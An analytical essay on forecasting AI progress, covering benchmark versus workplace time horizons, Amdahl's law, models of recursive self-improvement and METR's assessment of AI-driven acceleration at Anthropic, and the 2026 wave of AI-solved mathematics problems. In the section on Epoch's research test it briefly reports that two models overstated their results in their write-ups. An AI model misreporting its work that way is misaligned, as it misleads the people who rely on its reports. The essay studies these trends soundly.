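Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports Google DeepMind's figures from October, published around the release of its Gemini 4 Argon model. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

Both can be true, because an engineer may type two sentences of guidance and let the model write 500 lines. The share of lines that AI writes shows how much typing it has replaced. The 88% is more informative about how many engineers Google could do without, although it counts a change that needed one hint the same as one that an engineer mostly wrote. It also isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because it covers code changes of every size, while OpenAI's figure covers only tasks of two to four hours.

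### Six hours on the benchmark, twelve minutes at work

To test the benchmark horizons, Naam compared them with the horizons implied by OpenAI's and Google's internal data. He estimated the benchmark horizons by converting the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of the models behind each company's data into METR time horizons, using the statistical link between the two measures. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

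Naam also compares the internal horizons with the 26.7 hours he cites for the best model on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Multiplying those by the ratios of 33 and 41 gives matched benchmark horizons of a little over six hours. The smaller ratios are fairer because the larger ones also include the difference between the best model on the index and the models the two companies reported on.

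Under METR's formula, a time horizon of twelve minutes is compatible with agents completing 46% of tasks that last two to four hours. The table below applies the formula to OpenAI's published success rates. It treats every task in a group as having the length at the geometric midpoint of the group's range, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer.

| Implied horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
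| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6× |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The success rate at OpenAI falls slowly as tasks get longer, so agents do fairly well on long tasks but fail too many short ones to reach 80%.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap between the benchmark and real work is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and the table supports this. If benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow almost fourfold in seven months, while OpenAI's 80% horizon grew by less than a third. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is faster than METR's original trend. So real work is falling far behind the benchmark at 80% reliability, but only slightly behind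 at 50%.

The 80% figure is also sensitive to small changes in the results. The published groups start at two hours, so the 16-minute estimate comes from extending a curve far below the data. If agents had completed 32% of the longest tasks instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would rise to 28 minutes, even though the agents would have done worse. METR's own 80% horizons have the same quirk. Naam is probably right that agents are much less reliable at work than on benchmarks, but a few months of such data is too little to tell how quickly that is changing.

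### The index, Anthropic and impossible tasks

One of three objections Naam records in an addendum is that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. An error in the index would carry over to the converted horizons, but to account for a factor of 33, or about five doublings, it would have to be 20 to 25 points, roughly a year and a half of recent progress. METR's direct tests also fit the conversion. They put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about a working week. If 80% horizons are a fifth as long, Astra's would be about eight hours, close to the six in Naam's comparison.

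Naam's other comparison, with *AI 2027*, doesn't depend on the index. The AI Futures Project published that scenario in 2025. It describes AI taking over AI research within a few years and includes a forecast of time horizons. At 80% success, the forecast horizon is 111 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times Google's.

The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and he has a point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up research there, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Nobody outside Anthropic can rule out that its agents do much better at real work. But a lead at Anthropic would not explain why OpenAI's models do so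 much worse on OpenAI's work than their benchmark scores suggest.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR checks its tasks for faults, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make a bad idea work. If more than a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach an 80% success rate. If 10% of the tasks at OpenAI are impossible, leaving them out raises the October success rates to 51% and 39%, and the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26. If 20% are impossible, the horizon rises to 44 minutes, which would shrink Naam's ratio from 33 to about 12.

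Errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans add more uncertainty. If these errors make METR's horizons too long by a factor of 2.3, which ErnestScribbler found possible, and a fifth of OpenAI's tasks are impossible, the ratio falls to a little over 5. The gap is still large after these two generous corrections, so Naam's main finding holds, though the exact number probably doesn't.

The effect of this gap on forecasts depends on whether it stays constant. If AI's time horizon on real work is always 33 times shorter than on the benchmark, the reasoning from the thousandfold pond applies again, and the delay is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ 33. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, forecasters would have to push their dates back by about 18 months, which would do little to reassure anyone alarmed by those dates. But if the gap keeps widening, adding a fixed delay won't correct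 the forecasts, and a forecast for real work has to be based on data from real work.

### Tasks without an answer key

The gap is probably widest where nobody can check the answer automatically. Reinforcement learning needs a quick way to tell good attempts from bad ones, but a researcher who chooses a new direction may not learn for a year whether it was a good choice.

Kinniment and colleagues therefore added tasks that call for judgment to METR's November evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the results didn't surprise him.

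OpenAI's data show the same pattern. In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes the November interviews, in which researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

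METR's count of zero useful designs does not show a permanent limit, just as a passer-by who saw no lilies on the pond on day 10 could not conclude that none would appear. The count stays at zero until a model passes some threshold, so it doesn't measure how quickly models are approaching that threshold.

In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd's (2026) main reply to people who expect judgment to hold AI back is that they confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. He thinks AI is a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check but is improving quickly at them too, because training on checkable tasks carries over to others and most tasks can be checked eventually. He allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than the rest.

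Todd and Naam disagree less about the size of the gap than their titles suggest. Two years of progress is a factor of almost 50 at 131 days per doubling, and about 100 at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam's factors of 33 and 41 would therefore be a little less than Todd's couple of years, although the two describe different sets of tasks. They disagree mainly about speed. Todd's case depends on hard-to-check skills improving nearly as fast as coding has, and the exceptions he allows include research taste, the skill OpenAI's researchers found lacking.

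### More code, few more releases

Even very capable agents can have only a modest effect on what a company produces. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match the coding activity either.

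A rule from computer engineering explains how this can happen. In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can be split among them. The same arithmetic applies to a job in which AI speeds up some steps and people do the others at their old pace:

S = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, k is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole job. If AI makes 80% of the work instantaneous, s is 0.8 and s/k is zero, so S is 1/0.2, or 5. Speeding up that 80% therefore can't make the whole job more than five times faster.

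The law fits the software study with reasonable numbers. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases came out 1.3 times as fast, coding must have been about 36% of the work of making a release. The rest of the work would be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with users. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only 56%. This is a rough calculation, since the 2.8 comes from "up to 180%", which is the top of a range, and more code doesn't always mean faster progress on the same product.

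OpenAI's survey suggests something similar. By October, agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. Yet when OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up for three months' access to the best agents, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, someone who would make that trade believes that agents make the remaining people at least 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as productive. By that measure, nearly six workdays of agent time add about as much as two thirds of a researcher's day. The question was hypothetical, so the answers may not predict what people would do.

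OpenAI says that agents are good at fixing faults in its research infrastructure, and that one team has stopped holding office hours for colleagues who need help with them. As agents remove such delays, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and to limit further progress.

### After the last human step

Amdahl's limit on speedup depends on the share of work that people still do, and it disappears if that share falls to zero. Anyone who expects slow change because people still do 20% of the work is relying on a fivefold limit that may not last. The middle column of the table shows how the limit rises as AI takes over the remaining steps.

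| Share of work automated | Speed-up if automated steps take no time | Speed-up if they take a tenth of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2× | 1.8× |
| 80% | 5× | 3.6× |
| 90% | 10× | 5.3× |
| 95% | 20× | 6.9× |
| 99% | 100× | 9.2× |
| 100% | no limit | 10× |

Suppose AI takes over another 5% of the original work every year and does it instantly. The job goes twice as fast after ten years, four times as fast after fifteen, and ten times as fast after eighteen. After twenty years, no human work is left. Most of the speedup comes in the last few years, even though automation advances by the same amount each year. This is a better argument for sudden change than the lily pond because it accounts for bottlenecks and doesn't depend on exponential growth.

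The sudden finish depends on two assumptions. The first is that the automated steps take almost no time. In the right-hand column, where they take a tenth of the time they used to, going from 95% to full automation increases the job's speed by less than 50%. Agents write code quickly, but experiments have to run on a limited number of chips, and OpenAI names computing power as a constraint that may matter more as others ease. The second assumption is that the last steps are no harder to automate than the earlier ones. Companies begin with the easiest steps, so the last 5% could take longer to automate than the first 50%.

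The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic estimates its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Of the published figures, this one most resembles a pond filling up, because the share doubled more than four times in six months and two more doublings would bring it to 100%. But Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. Even at 100%, people would still choose the tasks and supervise the work, and the time this took would limit the overall speed of research and development.

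## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The lily in the riddle always takes one day to double, but AI's doubling time could keep shrinking because companies now use AI to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next models. If each generation of AI makes the next one arrive sooner, a forecast that assumes a fixed doubling time will give dates that are too late.

This feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement. In a July research note, METR (2026) complained that some people use the term for any feedback, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for AI that improves itself without human help. These are very different claims, and a simple model shows how they differ.

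### The simplest feedback model

Let A be the level of AI capability. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists often use:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here k is a constant, and r describes how strongly today's level affects the speed of progress. The time needed to go from A to 2A is proportional to A^(1−r), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential, like the lily's. Doublings take longer and longer if r is less than 1, and get quicker if r is greater than 1, which makes growth faster than exponential.

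The table shows the length of each doubling in months when the first takes a year.

| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 | 11.2 years |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.8 years |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.9 years |

In the bottom row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into two years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case like this in 1985. If AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on, they also double their own speed, so the next doubling takes half as long. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The equation stops being a good description at some point, just as an exponential stops describing a lily's growth when the pond is running out of space.

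AI can speed up research without setting off an intelligence explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the two with a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. If the number is above 1, the effects of each improvement compound from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade. AI progress could be fast even with a number below 1, and the number could pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

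Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether AI is speeding up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. They calculate that for this to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 9% a point compounds to a 3.3-fold rise in research productivity each year, and 15% to a sevenfold rise. By this estimate, the feedback is already large but still too weak to sustain acceleration. They call the calculation back-of-the-envelope, find signs that the feedback is getting stronger, and don't rule out that it will soon be strong enough.

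### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence of an actual speed-up comes from METR, which examined Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026 at the company's invitation, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models.

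*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team interviewed about 15 employees and saw performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR's estimate of a 1.9× speed-up since October 2025 is based on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimate ranged from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4× when METR included models from other companies. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, on which AI does better than on ordinary work.

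Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimate was about 1.7× before METR added the newest internal models. He concedes that, going by public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. That would be a discontinuity and would provide little evidence about the future.

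METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% applies to the extra speed, AI assistance alone has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate, or only 1.3 times using the 1.4× estimate.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it wanted to withhold anything that could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but it acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Accepting the figure therefore means trusting METR's judgment. One reason to trust it is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't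 confirming what it already believed.

The finding matters for Anthropic because its safety policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company reaches this threshold when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. An estimate of 1.9× meets the twofold requirement only if rounded up, and an estimate of 1.4× does not meet it. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might reach the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks Anthropic already has. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July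 models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From twice the progress to ten times the researcher

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, and AI has mainly sped up improvements in algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double.

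Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so that research output is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

With the same number of chips, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She then raises the figure to account for a faster company using up the easy ideas sooner, which gives a speed-up of about ten times. Each researcher would have to do ten days of work in one. Replacing each researcher with a team of ten would not be enough, because ten people get in each other's way.

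This chain of reasoning magnifies any initial error. The table follows Cotra's first two steps, using industry-wide growth rates of 5× a year for training compute and 3× a year for algorithmic efficiency. It assumes that the index rises with the logarithm of compute and efficiency combined, and that AI causes the whole speed-up.

| Speed-up of overall progress | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of researchers |
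| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.6× |
| 1.4× | 2.0× | 3.9× |
| 1.9× | 3.2× | 10× |
| 2.9× | 5.7× | 32× |

METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 becomes 1.6 to 32. In the top row, AI is a good assistant, while in the bottom row AI does nearly all the research work.

Cotra supports the tenfold figure with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. These reports are weaker evidence than they seem, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up also requires AI to take over or greatly accelerate at least 90% of the original work, and Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of it in August. The two percentages don't contradict each other, because AI can speed up work that it doesn't lead, but the speed-ups in the lower rows of the table require a lot of such work.

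Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reads the assessment similarly, and the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier a few days after it came out. But METR compared only two periods, which can't show whether the acceleration is compounding. A company that switched once from a slow exponential to a faster one would produce the same result as a company whose doubling time will keep shrinking. The two cases will differ only in whether the pace keeps rising through 2027.

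### A steady line at Google

In October, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speedup in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

Google's Argon scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, tying with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and trailing only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as the closest Gemini had come to the frontier since February. A company that moves 1.9 times as fast as before for a year should gain most of a year's ordinary progress on a rival that keeps to its old pace. Anthropic's public models show no such lead over Google's. Its internal models may have one, and Google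 may have used more chips to match the gains Anthropic got from AI, but the public record fits a speed-up closer to 1.4× better than one of 1.9×.

Six weeks later, the company seemed to change its position. The News International reported an interview, published on November 29, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

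Kavukcuoglu and the October report could both be right. If ideas get harder to find, a company needs more research effort every year just to stay on its trend. AI could supply a large part of that effort while the index keeps rising in a straight line. AI would then be a major factor in the gains without having sped them up, and progress would slow if Google stopped using it. Things may also have changed in those six weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely. The interview isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, while the October report at least refers to a measured trend.

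### The method two models did not find

Epoch AI tested whether AI can carry out a whole research project that ends in a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It chose a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked models that had never seen the paper to find their own method that improved training by as much.

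Neither model came close to the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the method and still did not fully match it.

Owen and Bye compared AI with a human success, which is a high bar because researchers try many ideas that don't work and publish the ones that do. Most human researchers, given the same budget and a few weeks, would probably also fall well short. The sample is small, with one technique and two models. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that AI can already replace the people who come up with new methods.

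AI can speed up research without inventing anything, so this doesn't count against METR's finding. A researcher with a good idea still has to write the code, prepare the data, start the runs and diagnose any crashes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor.

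Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a bigger worry for anyone who relies on those reports. A human researcher who checks every claimed improvement loses some of the time that AI saved, and one who doesn't will overestimate how fast the work is going.

### Scarce chips and harder ideas

Three limits could keep feedback from turning into an explosion, and the first is the supply of chips for experiments. A company that has ten times as many ideas gains little if it can't test more of them than before. How much this matters depends on whether thinking can substitute for testing. Cotra's square-root formula assumes it can, though imperfectly. If it can't, faster researchers will spend more of their time waiting for results.

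Cunningham and colleagues list other inputs that could run short in the same way. AI agents need chips to run on, new models need training compute and good data, and people may have to keep choosing research directions if AI chooses them poorly.

The second limit is that ideas get harder to find. The economist Charles Jones built this into a model of technological progress in 1995, and Ord shows what happens to it when AI does the research. Here A stands for how efficiently AI software uses computing power. With a fixed number of chips, doubling A doubles the amount of AI labour. The exponent in the feedback equation then becomes

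r = 1 + λ − β

The constant λ measures how much extra labour helps. It is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and less than 1 if they duplicate each other's work or compete for chips. The constant β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential only if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra labour more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

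With λ = 0.5, as in Cotra's formula, β determines whether doublings speed up or slow down. If β is 0.4, then r is 1.1 and each doubling takes 7% less time than the last. If β is 0.6, then r is 0.9 and each doubling takes 7% more. After ten doublings, the doubling time has halved in the first case and doubled in the second. But a 7% difference is far smaller than the errors in any existing measure of AI progress. Ord also concludes from his more general models that small differences near the borderline determine the outcome, and that the available measurements are too rough to detect them.

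Past research suggests that feedback from the stock of ideas alone is too weak to sustain steady growth. Cunningham and colleagues report that growth in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more researchers, and studies of software and AI algorithms reach a similar conclusion. Those studies cover a time when progress did not produce new researchers, and nobody has measured whether AI labour changes the result. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

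### A floor under each generation

Ord's own contribution concerns the third limit, the time each turn of the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time. This differs from the doubling time. If a loop takes a year and multiplies capability by 1,000, the doubling time is about five weeks, but the improved AI can't start on its successor until the year is over.

A company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before it helps with the next one, but the equation at the start assumes that every gain feeds back instantly. Ord proves that if each generation takes at least some fixed amount of time, capability can't reach infinity by any date, however large the gain from each generation. Only finitely many generations fit before that date, and each adds a finite amount.

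An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this loop to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Improving the main phase of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. AI might shorten all of these loops, though probably not to zero.

He therefore expects an explosion, if one happens, to go through phases. At first people do the research and growth is exponential. As AI takes over, each generation takes less time, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, capability approaches some ceiling, making the whole curve logistic.

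In a hypothetical example, each generation of AI doubles capability, the first takes six months, and each later one takes two thirds as long as the one before.

| Generations completed | Months elapsed, no floor | Months elapsed, floor of one month | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2× |
| 3 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 8× |
| 5 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 32× |
| 7 | 16.9 | 17.6 | 128× |
| 17 | 17.98 | 27.6 | 131,072× |

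Capability reaches infinity in month 18 without a floor, whereas with one it has grown 128-fold by then and keeps doubling every month. The two columns are identical for the first fifteen months, so data from that period would not reveal the floor, just as early measurements of the lily do not reveal the pond's edge.

### How late the limits might bind

Although the floor in the example keeps capability from becoming infinite, capability still grows about 4,000-fold in the following year. Limits like this are good arguments against a mathematical singularity, but anyone worried about the next two years also needs to know when those limits start to matter.

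These limits might not slow progress much until late. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a company that triples its efficiency can run three times as many experiments on the same chips, or finish the same training run in a third of the time. The second limit also allows a lot of progress. Algorithmic efficiency now doubles about every 7.6 months. If automation suddenly made algorithmic research ten times as fast, and each doubling then took 7% longer than the last, progress would gradually slow (r = 0.9). Efficiency would still rise a thousandfold in about eleven months, compared with more than six years at today's rate. Ord makes the same point using a speed-up that doesn't compound. If research permanently ran ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

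METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that statement, but the economists' model supports the same conclusion. In a July note, two members of Cunningham's group at METR considered possible shortages of data, computing power and experiments. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of them and concluded that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

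That is a weaker claim than saying one is likely. Algorithms have so far improved while compute grew rapidly, and nobody knows how much they would improve without that growth. A tenfold speed-up of research is also much more than METR found. Even its central estimate implies that algorithms are improving only about three times as fast as before. The ceiling could also be low for some abilities and high for others. Ord suspects that, even with unlimited computing power, AI may level off on problems whose answers a computer can't check.

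The feedback should therefore continue longest in fields where checking is quick and experiments are unnecessary. Mathematics is the clearest example, because proofs need no laboratory and computers can verify them.

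## The sudden wave of solved mathematics problems

In 2023 the leading AI models struggled with arithmetic (Understanding AI, *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On July 19 Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced that an AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem in algebra. Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified the result by the next morning. On November 20 Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the pattern of the prime numbers and was then arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

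Of all the evidence about AI, this wave of solutions looks most like day 29 on the pond. To measure how unusual the wave was, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of papers in zbMATH Open, the main index of the mathematical literature. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to December 2. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four, in 1984 and 2008.

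| Rank | Share solved per year, 1975–2025 | Annual rate since May 2026 | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–10 | 1.0% | 95% | 96× |
| 11–30 | 1.0% | 38% | 39× |
| 31–100 | 1.1% | 62% | 57× |
| 101–300 | 1.3% | 60% | 47× |

The problems AI solved resemble the ones people solve. Explicit counterexamples, which one might expect a machine to find by searching, make up a fifth of the AI results in the top 300 and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

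Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes a later part of Binder's post, where Binder credits 88 of the 95 recent solutions in the top 300 to AI or to people working with it, and the other seven to people alone. At their old pace, people alone would have solved about two in that time, so mathematicians may have been hurrying, some may have had help they didn't mention, or they may have been unusually lucky.

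### Steady ability and crowded problems

A count like Binder's can shoot up without any sudden growth in ability. Suppose that an AI has a single level of mathematical ability, that each problem has a difficulty, and that the AI solves every problem whose difficulty is below its ability. Then

problems solved per month = v × f(a)

where v is how fast ability rises and f(a) is how many problems there are per unit of difficulty at the AI's current level a. If v never changes, the solving rate still rises fiftyfold when the AI reaches a level where problems are fifty times as dense.

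Famous open problems are similar in difficulty because mathematicians have already solved the ones they found easy, so almost none of those left are below the level of a strong professional. An AI that improves steadily from arithmetic to the edge of human ability solves none of them for years, and then becomes able to solve many at about the same time.

The table below assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve and that ability rises by the same amount every month. It also assumes that one of the 100 problems was within reach in June 2026 and 32 in December.

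| Date | Problems within reach |
| --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 0 |
| March 2026 | 0 |
| June 2026 | 1 |
| September 2026 | 8 |
| December 2026 | 32 |
| March 2027 | 68 |
| June 2027 | 92 |
| September 2027 | 99 |

Two numbers determine this curve, so its agreement with Binder's count is not evidence that the model is right. But the curve does show that the problems must cluster tightly, with nearly all of them within 15 months of AI progress.

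A 15-month range is plausible even for a list of the hardest problems in mathematics, given the current pace of AI progress. As a rough lower bound, Binder supposes that one of these problems would take a person about as much work as an average paper, or 0.37 years. Andrew Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, 19 times as long. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest results, it grows 19-fold in about 15 months. The match is partly luck, since METR's rate comes from software and AI research tasks. Some of the remaining problems may also be far harder than Fermat's, in which case the last rows of the table are much too optimistic.

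### Thirty steps without a mistake

An AI's chance of solving a single problem can also rise abruptly, because one false step can ruin a proof. If an AI gets each step right with probability q, its mistakes are independent and it can't go back to repair them, it completes a proof of n steps with probability qⁿ. Raising its accuracy per step from 90% to 99% therefore raises the share of 30-step proofs it completes from 4% to 74%.

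In this table, the error rate per step halves from each row to the next.

| Errors per step | Accuracy per step | Success on 30 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 80% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 4% |
| 5% | 95% | 21% |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 47% |
| 1.25% | 98.75% | 69% |
| 0.625% | 99.4% | 83% |

Someone who marks only complete proofs would see the AI go from useless to good within three or four rows, even though marking individual steps would show that it was already decent and kept getting better.

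Researchers argued about this effect for years under the name "emergent abilities". Jason Wei and colleagues introduced the term for language models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one example, models got almost no arithmetic problems right through several tenfold increases in training compute, and then their scores rose sharply.

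Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump came from how answers were scored. An answer to an addition problem counted as correct only if every digit was right, which is a smaller version of the 30-step table. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

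Later work supports part of each position. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tests, models do no better than guessing until their error in predicting text falls below a certain value, even when the scoring gives partial credit. So the choice of score explains many of the jumps, but probably not all.

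The jump is still important even if another measure improves smoothly. A proof with a fatal error in step 17 is of little use to a mathematician who needs a proof, and for that purpose going from 4% to 74% is as sudden as it looks. The smooth measure is valuable as a warning, because someone who tracked errors per step would have seen the change coming while the success rate was still close to zero.

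### Tests that stop at 100%

A test with a maximum score of 100% has the opposite fault, because it makes progress look slow at the end. While an AI is too weak for nearly every question, its score hardly moves. The score climbs quickly as the AI's ability passes the difficulty of most questions, then slows because few unsolved questions are left. The score follows this S-curve whether ability is rising steadily or speeding up.

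One example is a test on which each extra point of ability doubles the odds of a right answer, and the odds are even when ability is zero.

| Period | Steady ability | Score | Accelerating ability | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −4 | 6% | −4 | 6% |
| 2 | −2 | 20% | −3 | 11% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | −1 | 33% |
| 4 | 2 | 80% | 2 | 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 94% | 6 | 98% |

The accelerating AI gains four points of ability in the last period, its largest gain so far, but its score rises by only 18 percentage points, compared with 47 in the period before. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that its progress was slowing.

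People have made mistakes in both directions with such tests. In early 2026, Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, drew exponential curves through the scores on four of them. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* points out that one of his curves, for a test of how often AI beats human experts at professional work, stood at 87% on March 5 and doubled every 237 days. It would have passed 100%, the highest possible score, around April 21 and reached 110% by the summer.

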